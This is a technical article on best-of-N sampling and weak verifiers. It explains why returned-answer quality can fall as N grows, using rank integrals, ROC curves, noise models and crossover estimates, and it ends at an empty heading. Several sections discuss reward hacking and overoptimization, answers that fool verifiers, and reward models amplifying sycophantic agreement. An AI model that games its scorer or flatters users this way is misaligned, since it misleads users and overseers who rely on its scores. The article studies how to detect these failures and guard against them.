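# When best-of-N sampling makes answers worse: finding and fixing a weak verifier

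## Sampling many answers and keeping the best-scored one

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time and picks each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Best-of-N sampling makes use of this variation without changing the model. It draws N answers to one prompt, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score.

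The generator is the language model that writes the answers, and the scorer is whatever rates them. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) separates what each contributes. The generator provides coverage, meaning that at least one of the answers is correct, and the scorer provides precision, meaning that it can pick out a correct one. Drawing more answers improves coverage but not precision, and it gives the scorer more wrong answers to sort through.

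Rejection sampling is closely related to best-of-N. The system sets a threshold in advance, draws answers one at a time, and returns the first whose score reaches the threshold. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the two methods this way and notes a practical difference. Best-of-N always draws N answers, while the number drawn in rejection sampling depends on how often answers reach the threshold. If one answer in twenty does, the system draws twenty on average. However, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) uses "rejection sampling" and "best-of-n" interchangeably, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers do the same. In statistics, where the name originated, rejection sampling accepts each draw with a calculated probability, so that the accepted draws follow a chosen target distribution.

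### A small example

Suppose someone asks a model to explain a tax rule, and the model writes four answers. A scorer rates each answer from 0 to 1. An expert also rates each one from 1 to 10, but the system never sees the expert's ratings.

| Answer | Scorer's score | Expert's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 6 |
| B | 0.40 | 3 |
| C | 0.80 | 8 |
| D | 0.90 | 4 |

Best-of-4 returns D, a polished answer that cites a nonexistent provision. Rejection sampling with a threshold of 0.75, taking the answers in order, rejects A and B and returns C. A threshold of 0.85 also rejects C and returns D. Answer D is a false positive, a wrong answer that the scorer rates highly. The scorer is still useful, because it ranks the worst answer last and orders four of the six pairs correctly.

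### Kinds of scorer

Some scorers are programs that check an answer mechanically. A test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Both return pass or fail. However, a test suite can pass a wrong program, and few questions come in a form that Lean can check.

A trained verifier learns from answers marked right or wrong and estimates the probability that a new answer is correct. A reward model learns from human preferences instead. For WebGPT, a system that answered questions using a web browser, Nakano and colleagues showed people two answers to the same question and asked which was better. They trained the final reward models on about 16,000 such comparisons. The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted log-odds that a person prefers one to the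 other, so a one-point lead means a predicted chance of about 73% that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The scores therefore predict what raters will prefer, and they reflect correctness only to the extent that raters prefer correct answers.

The cheapest option is to prompt an ordinary language model to act as a judge, with no special training. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) call both these judges and reward models weak verifiers, because their scores are noisy and they often accept wrong answers. Among the verifiers they assembled, the rate of picking a correct answer differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

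### Returning an answer and filtering training data

One use of sampling and scoring is to choose the answer that a user receives. Dorner and colleagues give the "high compute" mode of Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of best-of-N. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, links related techniques to the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which spend extra computation on each query.

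The other purpose is to make training data. The developer samples many answers, keeps those that the scorer approves, and trains a model to imitate them. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 answers from a small model to each of 100 arithmetic-style problems, 19,200 in all, and kept the correct ones after removing duplicates. Only 595 of the remaining 7,961 answers came from the hard problems, so the filter had skewed the data towards what the model could already do. Makers of coding agents also filter this way. According to *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026), the standard recipe discards every run whose patch fails the tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers of that reasoning model collected about 600,000 reasoning samples through rejection sampling. For some of them, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answer against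 the known solution.

A scorer's mistakes do more damage when it picks an answer for a user than when it supplies the reward in training. One false positive at the top of the ranking is enough to spoil the user's result. In training, a false positive is one example among thousands, and random errors partly cancel. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested one verifier in both roles on grade-school mathematics problems. The verifier selected among 32 answers and also supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. When Hou flipped 10% of its verdicts at random, selection kept 57% of the gain that a perfect verifier would have given, while the two training runs kept 91% and 106% of theirs. Training offered much less protection against a systematic error. When Hou replaced the verifier with a check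 of the answer's format alone, the training runs kept only 30% and 16% of the gain, and selection kept essentially none.

### What to plot against N

Four quantities describe how best-of-N behaves as N grows. The example above is small enough that we can calculate them exactly by averaging over every way of drawing N of the four answers.

| N | Scorer's own score | Held-out judge curve | Oracle line | Selection gap |
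|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 5.67 | 6.67 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 |

As N grows, the average score that the scorer gives to the returned answer cannot fall, because an extra draw replaces the current best answer only if it scores higher. This is true of any scorer, even one that assigns scores at random. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that if the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected top score among N answers is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean and comes close to that limit when N is large. The limit is about 3.0 standard deviations at N = 100 and 4.3 at N = 10,000, so the top score keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

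For the same reason, developers cannot use a scorer's own scores to show that it is better than a rival. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves that, among all ways of ranking the same sampled answers, ranking by a given reward model always yields the highest score on that reward model. The average reward of the selected answers also rises with N because the maximum of a larger sample tends to be higher, so the rise is not evidence that the answers improved.

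That requires a held-out judge, meaning a source of ratings (ideally human) that is not used to train the scorer or choose the answer. The held-out judge curve is the judge's average rating of the returned answer at each N. This curve need not rise with N. In the example, it rises from N = 1 to N = 2 because a second draw often prevents answer B from being returned. It then falls because D is more likely to be among the draws as N grows, and D gets the highest score whenever it appears. The turning point, the N after which the curve starts to fall, is 2.

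The oracle line gives the quality that the system would reach if it always returned the truly best of the N answers. It never falls either. For tasks with right and wrong answers it has a standard name, pass@N: the share of prompts for which at least one of N answers is correct. Take a single prompt and let p be the probability that one answer to it is correct. If the draws are independent, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, and therefore

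pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.1 this comes to 0.65 at N = 10 and over 0.99 at N = 50.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Imagine two prompts, one that the generator solves half the time and one that it never solves. With ten samples the average pass@10 is 0.50, but putting the average p of 0.25 into the formula gives 0.94. Guessing p from a limited number of samples and inserting the guess is also biased, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed. Their remedy is to draw n answers per problem, with n at least as large as the k of interest, count the c correct ones, and compute

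pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers, taken at random from the n, include no correct one. Averaging this over problems gives an unbiased estimate.

The selection gap is the distance between the oracle line and the held-out judge curve at the same N. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call it the generation-verification gap. With a perfect verifier, the gap is zero. In Hou's experiment, an errorless verifier choosing among 32 answers was right on 77.2% of problems, exactly the generator's pass@32. Imperfect scorers can come close to a zero gap. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A single attempt solved 67.0%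 of tasks, at least one of the eight was correct on 79.0%, and their selector reached 76.4%, a gap of 2.6 points.

A wide gap between the oracle line and the accuracy of the returned answers is a different symptom from a falling held-out judge curve. Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the oracle line rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best result from voting or reward models rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap grew by about 15 points, so most of the extra samples were wasted, but the returned answers got no worse. When the held-out judge curve falls, a smaller N would have given the user better answers.

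### An early report of the fall

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues described such a fall in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), one of the first studies of trained verifiers for language models. They had created GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and wanted a better way to solve them than training a model on worked solutions alone.

They first trained a generator on the problems for only two passes through the data, because longer training made its solutions too similar. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect based only on its final answer. They acknowledged that this method counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right number through bad reasoning. Finally, they trained a separate verifier on these labels to estimate, after each token, how likely a solution was to reach the correct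 answer. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier ranked highest.

A 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. The team estimated that the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. They then varied how many solutions the verifier ranked for each problem. The 6-billion-parameter system solved more of the test problems as that number rose to 400, and fewer beyond that. The held-out judge was the answer key to the test problems, so a change in raters' tastes cannot explain the decline.

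Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a wider search eventually runs too great a risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". "Adversarial" here describes the solutions' effect, since nobody designed them to deceive. The suggestion is plausible because the verifier was trained on 100 solutions per problem but then had to rank many more, and a kind of mistake that appears once in a thousand attempts at a problem will usually be missing from a sample of 100.

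They also found a partial remedy, which was to take a majority vote on the final answer among several top-ranked solutions instead of returning the top one. With 100 solutions, the best number of voters was three to five. With 3,200, it was about 30, a smaller fraction of the total (about 1%). If the top solution is wrong but those just below it agree on the right number, the vote returns the right number. The improvement from voting suggests that the verifier's ranking was informative near the top but least reliable at the very top.

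Later verifiers do not always show the pattern on this benchmark. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports GSM8K accuracy of 90.8%, 91.2% and 90.7% for one verifier at N = 32, 64 and 128, and 93.0%, 92.6% and 93.3% for another. These small changes in both directions look like noise. But it is well established that quality can rise and then fall as N grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this under controlled conditions in 2022, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) builds on it to develop a theory of how far to scale the method. The effect is usually called overoptimization, which means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

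When the 2021 verifier chose among 100 solutions, it improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Accuracy fell between 400 and 3,200 solutions, although the verifier had not changed. It is therefore hard to tell from a falling curve whether a verifier is poor in general or judges ordinary answers well but misjudges the rare ones it ranks first.

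## What a falling curve proves about the scorer

If the held-out judge curve truly falls, the scorer must be ranking some worse answers above better ones. A short calculation shows this for any scorer, from a test suite to a reward model, and also shows roughly where in the ranking the mistakes lie. A scorer that is right about almost every answer can still produce a steep fall.

### Quality at each rank

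All the answers that the generator might write to one prompt can be ranked by score. An answer's rank u is the share of answers that score below it, so the median answer has u = 0.5 and the top 1% begins at u = 0.99. g(u) is the average rating that the held-out judge gives to answers at rank u. If the scorer is perfect, g rises across all ranks, and if it assigns scores at random, g is flat at the generator's average rating.

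A newly drawn answer is equally likely to land at any rank. An answer at rank u wins a best-of-N draw only if the other N − 1 answers all rank below it. Each of them does so with probability u, so all of them do with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N answers may be the winner, which means that the winner's rank has probability density N u^(N−1). Averaging g over the winner's rank gives the held-out judge curve:

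V(N) = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) g(u) du.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) analysed best-of-N with this density. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) used the formula to work out when the curve can fall.

Best-of-N sampling uses the scores only to rank the answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its ranking is still perfect, so more samples cannot make the returned answers worse. A falling curve is therefore evidence of bad ranking, and badly calibrated scores alone cannot explain it.

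As N grows, the winning answers come from higher in the scorer's ranking. When N is large, about 63% come from the top 1/N of ranks and about 95% from the top 3/N. At N = 64, the top 1% of answers supplies 47% of the winners. A defect confined to that 1% would hardly change the scorer's average performance over all answers, but it would affect nearly half of the answers users receive.

### A scorer that ranks 99% of answers perfectly

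Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and g(u) = u for every rank up to 0.99. In the top 1%, however, the scorer has been taken in by some flaw, and quality there is only 0.2. The integral becomes

V(N) = N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.99^N).

| N | Average quality of the returned answer | Share of winners from the flawed top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 3% |
| 11 | 0.83 | 10% |
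| 30 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | over 99.9% |

The curve peaks at N = 11. At N = 100, the system uses a hundred times the computation of a single draw and returns answers of about the same quality. At N = 1,000, its answers are much worse than those from a single draw.

An ordinary test of the scorer would show little of this problem. If all answers at a given rank have the same quality, this scorer orders 98.4% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, because almost every mistake involves an answer in the top 1%, and few random pairs contain one.

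Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case from real text. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt from TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and scored them with a reward model. They defined true quality as equal to the score, except among the top-scoring answers, where quality fell as the score rose. As N grew, the true quality of the answers picked by best-of-N rose and then fell. When the flaw affected only the top 5% of answers, a softer selection rule, tuned against true quality, gave results about 10% better than plain best-of-N at around 50 samples and beyond.

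### Why a fall requires a misranking

To see why the curve cannot fall without such a flaw, consider what one more sample does. The new answer changes the result only if it outscores the best of the first N. Take any rank u. The result moves from below u to above it if the first N answers all rank below u, which has probability u^N, and the new one ranks above u, which has probability 1 − u. The gain from the extra sample is therefore

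V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dg(u),

where dg(u) is the change in g over a tiny step in rank. The weight u^N (1 − u) is never negative. If g never falls, no extra sample can lower the expected quality. If the curve does fall, then g must fall somewhere, which means that the scorer has placed worse answers above better ones.

The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so a decline at a given N mostly reflects roughly the top 1/N of the ranking. The 2021 GSM8K verifier's accuracy fell beyond 400 solutions per problem, which points to roughly the top 0.25% of solutions.

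Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes the curve can take: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. Gui and colleagues found real examples of two kinds of decline in a public collection with 32 answers per prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of the ranking were worse than the average answer, and all six involved short programming problems. With one model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy rose to a peak at N = 2, then fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others reduced accuracy starting at N = 2, with drops of 16.5 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B.

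The curve can turn more than once, so Khalaf and colleagues go too far when they also state that it turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve cannot turn more often than g does, which guarantees a single turn only if g turns once. Suppose g is 0.2 in the lower half of the ranking, 0.8 from there to the 95th percentile, 0.2 again above that, and 1 in the top 0.05%. The curve then rises to 0.65 at N = 4, falls to 0.24 around N = 90 and climbs above 0.93 by N = 5,000. A fall shows that the scorer misranks answers, but not that quality will keep falling as N grows.

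### Random noise in the scores

Every trained scorer makes errors, and the kind of error determines whether selecting hard enough on its scores eventually makes answers worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analysed the simplest case. The score is the true quality plus independent noise with an average of zero, and both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions. Write m for the average quality. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

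m + (s − m) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

In this case, expected quality rises in a straight line with score, so the curve cannot fall, though noise does reduce the gains. If the noise varies as much as quality does, an answer that scores four points above average is on average two points better than average. Choosing among 100 answers, a perfect scorer would return one about 2.5 standard deviations above average quality, while this noisy scorer would return one about 1.8 above. The noisy scorer loses the same 29% of the possible gain at every N.

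This holds even if quality is not normally distributed. Gui and colleagues show that with independent normal noise, the slope of expected quality against score equals the variance of quality among answers with that score, divided by the variance of the noise. Variances are never negative, so expected quality cannot fall as the score rises.

Heavy-tailed noise behaves differently. The probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so very large errors are rare but not negligible. Student's t-distribution and the lognormal distribution are both heavy-tailed.

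An answer can get an extreme score because it is excellent and the scorer's error is modest, or because it is ordinary and the error is huge. If the errors are normally distributed, each additional unit of error is much less likely than the one before, so an excellent answer is by far the more likely explanation for a very high score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 101 is almost as likely as an error of 100. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and the highest-scoring answers are about as good as the generator's average answer.

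Laplace noise, whose tail shrinks exactly exponentially, lies between these cases. With this noise, accuracy rises to a plateau as the system draws more samples. For example, if half of the answers are correct, correct answers score one point higher before noise, and the noise has a scale of one point, accuracy levels off at about 73%.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for answers whose score exceeds a threshold. If error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality, the expected quality of the accepted answers returns to the generator's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

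Accepting answers above a score threshold is rejection sampling, so Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N, with N from 1 to 65,536. In most of the simulations, quality had twice the standard deviation of the error, so the correlation between score and quality was about 0.89. With normal error, quality rose throughout the range. With lognormal or t-distributed error, quality rose and then declined in all six cases. Five of the declines began at an N of around 100 to 1,000, and the sixth began only near the end of the range. With error from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, selection never noticeably improved quality.

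If a scorer's errors are independent of answer quality, a better answer is at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one, whatever the errors' distribution, so the returned answer is on average at least as good as a single random draw at every N. A curve that drops below its starting level therefore shows that the scorer's errors depend on answer quality. Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B produced such curves on the programming problems.

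### Errors that favour bad answers

Evidence from real reward models also suggests that errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores were close to normally distributed, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Independent light-tailed errors should not cause a fall, yet Gao and colleagues had observed falls with their reward models, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors in those models probably depend on quality. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the models Gao and colleagues used might have had them.

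The scorer's noise can depend on answer quality even if it averages zero at every quality level. Suppose the noise is normal but more widely spread for poor answers than for good ones. For example, the scorer might be consistent about clear, correct explanations and erratic about confused ones. Gui and colleagues prove that as N grows, the winners come increasingly from the quality level with the widest noise, because the most extreme scores arise there. If that level is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than a random draw.

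They simulated six scorers of this kind, with answer quality ranging from about −1.7 to 1.7 around an average of zero. Four of the curves had clearly fallen by N = 512. In the worst case, quality fell 1.94 from its peak and ended below that of a random draw. One of the failing scorers still ordered 83% of pairs correctly. Kwa and colleagues give a milder example in which the scorer is noisy only on middling answers and exact on the rest. The noise averages zero and is light-tailed, but quality still returns to its starting level.

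A scorer can also consistently favor undesirable answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies answers that agree with a user's false claim instead of correcting it. For each kind of answer, it averages u^(N−1), the chance that an answer at score percentile u (as a fraction) outranks all the other draws. If this average is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones, best-of-N returns agreement more often than the generator alone would. Suppose agreeing answers make up 10% of all answers but 60% of the top 1% by score. At N = 100, 63% of the winners come from that top 1%, so at least 38% of the returned answers will endorse the false claim.

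Researchers often discuss such failures under the name of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use four categories that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018:

- **Regressional:** the score contains noise, and selection favours lucky answers as well as good ones. The case of normal noise belongs here.
- **Causal:** the score follows a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for instance, but choosing longer answers will not make them more informative.
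- **Extremal:** a pattern that holds among ordinary answers breaks down among unusual ones. Longer answers may be better up to a point, beyond which extra length only adds padding.
- **Adversarial:** the generator actively manipulates the scorer.

Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to be the main cause of the falls they measured, and thought the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial ones. The "adversarial solutions" that Cobbe and colleagues blamed for the GSM8K decline would count as extremal, despite their name. These categories describe causes and do not reliably predict the shape of the curve. For example, heavy-tailed independent noise is a regressional cause, but it can still make the curve fall.

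### Tasks with right and wrong answers

When every answer is either right or wrong, g(u) is the share of answers at rank u that are correct. The same reasoning can then be stated using the ROC curve, which shows how well a scorer separates right answers from wrong ones.

An ROC curve for one prompt plots T, the share of correct answers that score above a threshold, against F, the share of wrong answers that do. As the threshold falls, the point (F, T) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The area under the curve is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one.

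Dorner and colleagues express the accuracy of best-of-N through this curve. Let π be the share of the generator's answers that are correct. At the threshold with false positive rate F, a random answer falls below the threshold with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)).

Best-of-N returns a wrong answer when one of the N draws is wrong and the other N − 1 all score below it. Adding up these possibilities over all thresholds gives

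accuracy(N) = 1 − (1 − π) N ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

For a perfect verifier, T is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − π)^N, the pass@N of the previous section. To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of a small set of GSM8K problems and scored them with language models as verifiers. Their predictions from the ROC curves closely matched the accuracies they measured.

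They also prove that accuracy cannot fall as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as it moves away from the origin. This is the same condition as before, because the slope of the ROC curve at a given score is the frequency of that score among correct answers divided by its frequency among wrong ones. If the slope is k, the share of answers with that score that are correct is kπ / (kπ + 1 − π), which is g. A concave curve is steepest at the origin, where the highest scores are, so a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct.

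The slope at the origin also determines where accuracy ends up. If the curve starts at T = 0 with slope k, accuracy tends towards

kπ / (kπ + 1 − π)

as N grows. Take a prompt that the generator answers correctly a quarter of the time. With a slope of 9, accuracy approaches 75%. With a slope of 1, the top scores carry no information and accuracy ends at 25%, where it began. With a slope of one third, it ends at 10%. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, so that the curve starts above zero, accuracy approaches 100%. Rejection sampling with an ever stricter threshold has the same limit, so changing to that method does not rescue a scorer whose ROC curve begins badly.

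The area under the ROC curve can be a poor guide to accuracy at large N. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the verifier ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, except that it gives the top score to one wrong answer in fifty. The area is 0.98. With the share of correct answers fixed, accuracy at N = 2 depends only on the area, and it rises from 50% to 74%. Accuracy peaks at about 93% at N = 6. But one draw in a hundred is a wrong answer that outscores every correct one, and best-of-N fails whenever the sample includes one. Accuracy therefore falls to 37% at N = 100 and to under 1% at N = 500.

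### Averages over many prompts

Developers usually plot the average over many prompts, whereas g and the ROC curve are defined for a single prompt. Gui and colleagues show that the rank formula still holds for the average if g is replaced by its average across prompts at each rank, with answers ranked separately for each prompt. If no prompt's g ever fell, no prompt's curve could fall, and neither could their average. A true fall in the average therefore means that the scorer misranks answers on at least some prompts.

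Average accuracy can fall as N grows even if the scorer misranks answers on only a minority of prompts. Suppose that between N = 10 and N = 100, accuracy rises by two points on 90% of prompts and falls by 30 points on the rest. The average falls by 1.2 points, and a developer who sees only the average might wrongly conclude that the scorer is slightly unreliable everywhere. Separate curves for different kinds of prompt would show where accuracy falls.

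The developer must rank answers within each prompt because best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. A scorer may give high scores to answers on easy problems and low scores to answers on hard ones. Such a scorer can look excellent on a ROC curve that pools all the answers, even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one on any given problem.

### What the argument assumes

The argument requires the N answers to be independent draws from the same generator, with the same prompt and settings at every N. If a developer makes sampling more random to get more varied answers at large N, the generator's average quality may fall, and so may the curve, even with a good scorer. The argument also requires that an answer's score not depend on the other answers in the draw. A language model that compares all the candidates in one long prompt breaks this condition, since its judgement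 of an answer may change as the list grows.

The judge matters just as much, because the judge's ratings define g. If raters dislike long answers and the scorer correctly gives thorough ones higher scores, the curve can fall even as the answers improve. A fall therefore proves that the scorer and the judge rank answers differently, which is evidence against the scorer only if the judge is trustworthy.

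Finally, the fall must not be an accident of sampling. Developers often generate one pool of answers per prompt and compute the whole curve from it. Gui and colleagues prove that whenever such a curve changes direction, the measured quality of the pool's answers, plotted by rank, does too. However, a few unlucky ratings among the top-ranked answers can produce both changes.

### Why a flat or rising curve does not clear the scorer

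A curve that never falls does not prove that the scorer is good. A scorer that assigns random scores is useless, but its g is flat, so its curve never falls. A scorer whose curve rises steeply and later falls is more useful than a random one, provided that the developer stops at a sensible N.

A rising curve is weak evidence about answers that the test has barely reached. Gui and colleagues show that if two scorers differ only in the top share δ of their rankings, their curves at N differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full range of quality. If one scorer has a disastrous flaw in its top 0.01%, the flaw can lower average quality by at most 1% of the range at N = 100, which a typical evaluation would miss. At N = 10,000, it can lower average quality by as much as 63% of the range. One of their simulations used noise from a t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is only slightly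 heavier-tailed than a normal distribution. Theory guarantees that quality eventually declines in this case, but it was still rising at N = 512, the largest N they tried.

The average can also hide a growing number of bad answers. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 prompts made from film reviews. Average true quality rose with N, but so did the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model rated as good, from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. Part of this increase would happen with any imperfect scorer, because more draws give each prompt more chances to produce an answer the scorer rates as good. Still, a system that shows users every answer rated as good would have shown them twice as many unacceptable ones.

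## Where the curve turns, and whether small tests can predict it

A developer who has measured a rising curve up to N = 32 will want to know whether it still rises at N = 1,000. Researchers have derived several ways to estimate where the curve turns. Others have proved that, in general, results at small N are compatible with either complete success or complete failure at large N. Both can be true because each estimate relies on an assumption about the highest-scoring answers, which a small test rarely produces.

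### A contest between two top scores

On a task with right and wrong answers, best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer in the sample outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) build a theory on this comparison in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. If π is the share of the generator's answers that are correct, N draws contain about πN correct answers and (1 − π)N wrong ones.

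At small N, typical scores matter most. Going from one sample to two changes accuracy by

π(1 − π)(2A − 1),

where A is the area under the ROC curve. The curve therefore starts by rising if A is above one half. At large N, both top scores come from the far upper tails of their groups, and the group whose tail reaches higher wins. Since the start and the end of the curve depend on different properties of the scorer, the curve can take any of the four shapes listed in the previous section. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the means determine how the curve starts and the standard deviations determine how it ends.

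| Group with the higher mean score | Group with the wider spread | Accuracy at first | Accuracy at very large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises | Approaches 100% |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises | Approaches 0% |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls | Approaches 100% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls | Approaches 0% |

The second row shows the rise and fall that Cobbe and colleagues saw on GSM8K. This pattern requires a scorer that gives correct answers higher scores on average, but whose scores vary more for wrong answers. Most wrong answers then score low, but a few score extremely high.

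In this theory, more sampling keeps helping if the correct answers' scores have the heavier tail, though progress can be slow. With a perfect verifier, the error rate shrinks exponentially as N grows. With normally distributed scores, it shrinks roughly as a power of N. The exponent is the squared ratio of the correct answers' standard deviation to the incorrect answers', minus one. If that ratio is 1.2, the exponent is 0.44, and ten times as many samples cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.8, ignoring slower-changing factors.

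### Estimating the crossover

The highest of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. Let D be the mean score of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, and let S be the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores minus that of correct ones. If we ignore the difference between N, πN and (1 − π)N, the two top scores are level when D = S√(2 ln N). Solving for N gives

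N* = exp(D² / (2S²)).

If D is 1, N* is about 23 when S is 0.4, 260 when S is 0.3, and 270,000 when S is 0.2. A small error in measuring the spreads can therefore change N* by orders of magnitude.

Yano and colleagues call N* a leading-order scale, not the exact optimum, although it closely matched the observed peaks in their simulations with normal scores. We can calculate the exact curve for one case to see how large the difference may be. Suppose half the answers are correct, and that scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4 for wrong ones.

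| N | Probability that the returned answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 8 | 67% |
| 23 | 65% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 38% |

Accuracy peaks at about N = 8, well before N* = 23. It begins to fall when the best wrong answer starts to catch up with the best correct one, whereas N* is an estimate of the point where it has caught up. That estimate is too low, because √(2 ln m) overstates the top score in samples of moderate size, and the best wrong answer does not catch up until N is about 240. In this case, N* still gives the right order of magnitude for the peak, and a developer who stopped there would lose only about two percentage points of accuracy.

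### The evidence from 10,000 answers per problem

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on answers that Brown and colleagues had collected for *Large Language Monkeys*. The data cover 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 answers each. The problems come from MATH, GSM8K, MiniF2F (formal proofs of competition mathematics) and CodeContests (competitive programming). Six reward models scored the answers. To estimate accuracy at each N, the team drew N of the 10,000 answers at random, picked the highest-scoring one, and repeated this 1,000 times.

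Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, wrong answers also had the wider spread, so the theory predicts a rise and then a fall. The remaining figures imply steady improvement in about 18% of cases, steady decline in about 10%, and a fall followed by a recovery in about 1%.

These percentages measure how often the condition held, not how often accuracy fell within 10,000 samples. Average accuracy generally kept rising. With one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. But among the cases the team classed as reward hacking, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

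The condition probably predicts too many falls. A standard deviation measures spread on both sides of the mean, but an unusually low score never wins a best-of-N contest. On GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all six reward models' scores for wrong answers were skewed towards low scores, so part of their wider spread came from low scores that could not win. The normal distribution was also often a poor fit. For the Skywork model above, scoring MATH answers from Pythia-12B, the normal distribution passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for 41% of the sets of correct answers and only 9% of the sets of wrong ones.

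The published averages also show how unstable N* is. For MATH answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same Skywork model's scores had a mean of 8.3 and a variance of 7.1 for correct answers, and 4.7 and 12 for wrong ones. The formula then gives an N* of about 25,000. But a variance reported as 12 could be anything from 11.5 to 12.5, and this rounding alone can put N* anywhere from about 5,000 to over 200,000. With another reward model, RAMO, N* for the same answers is about 4. Each problem has its own turning point, so these averages cannot give a usable N for either model, but they do suggest that RAMO is much more likely to cause trouble at small N.

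### Stopping early without labels

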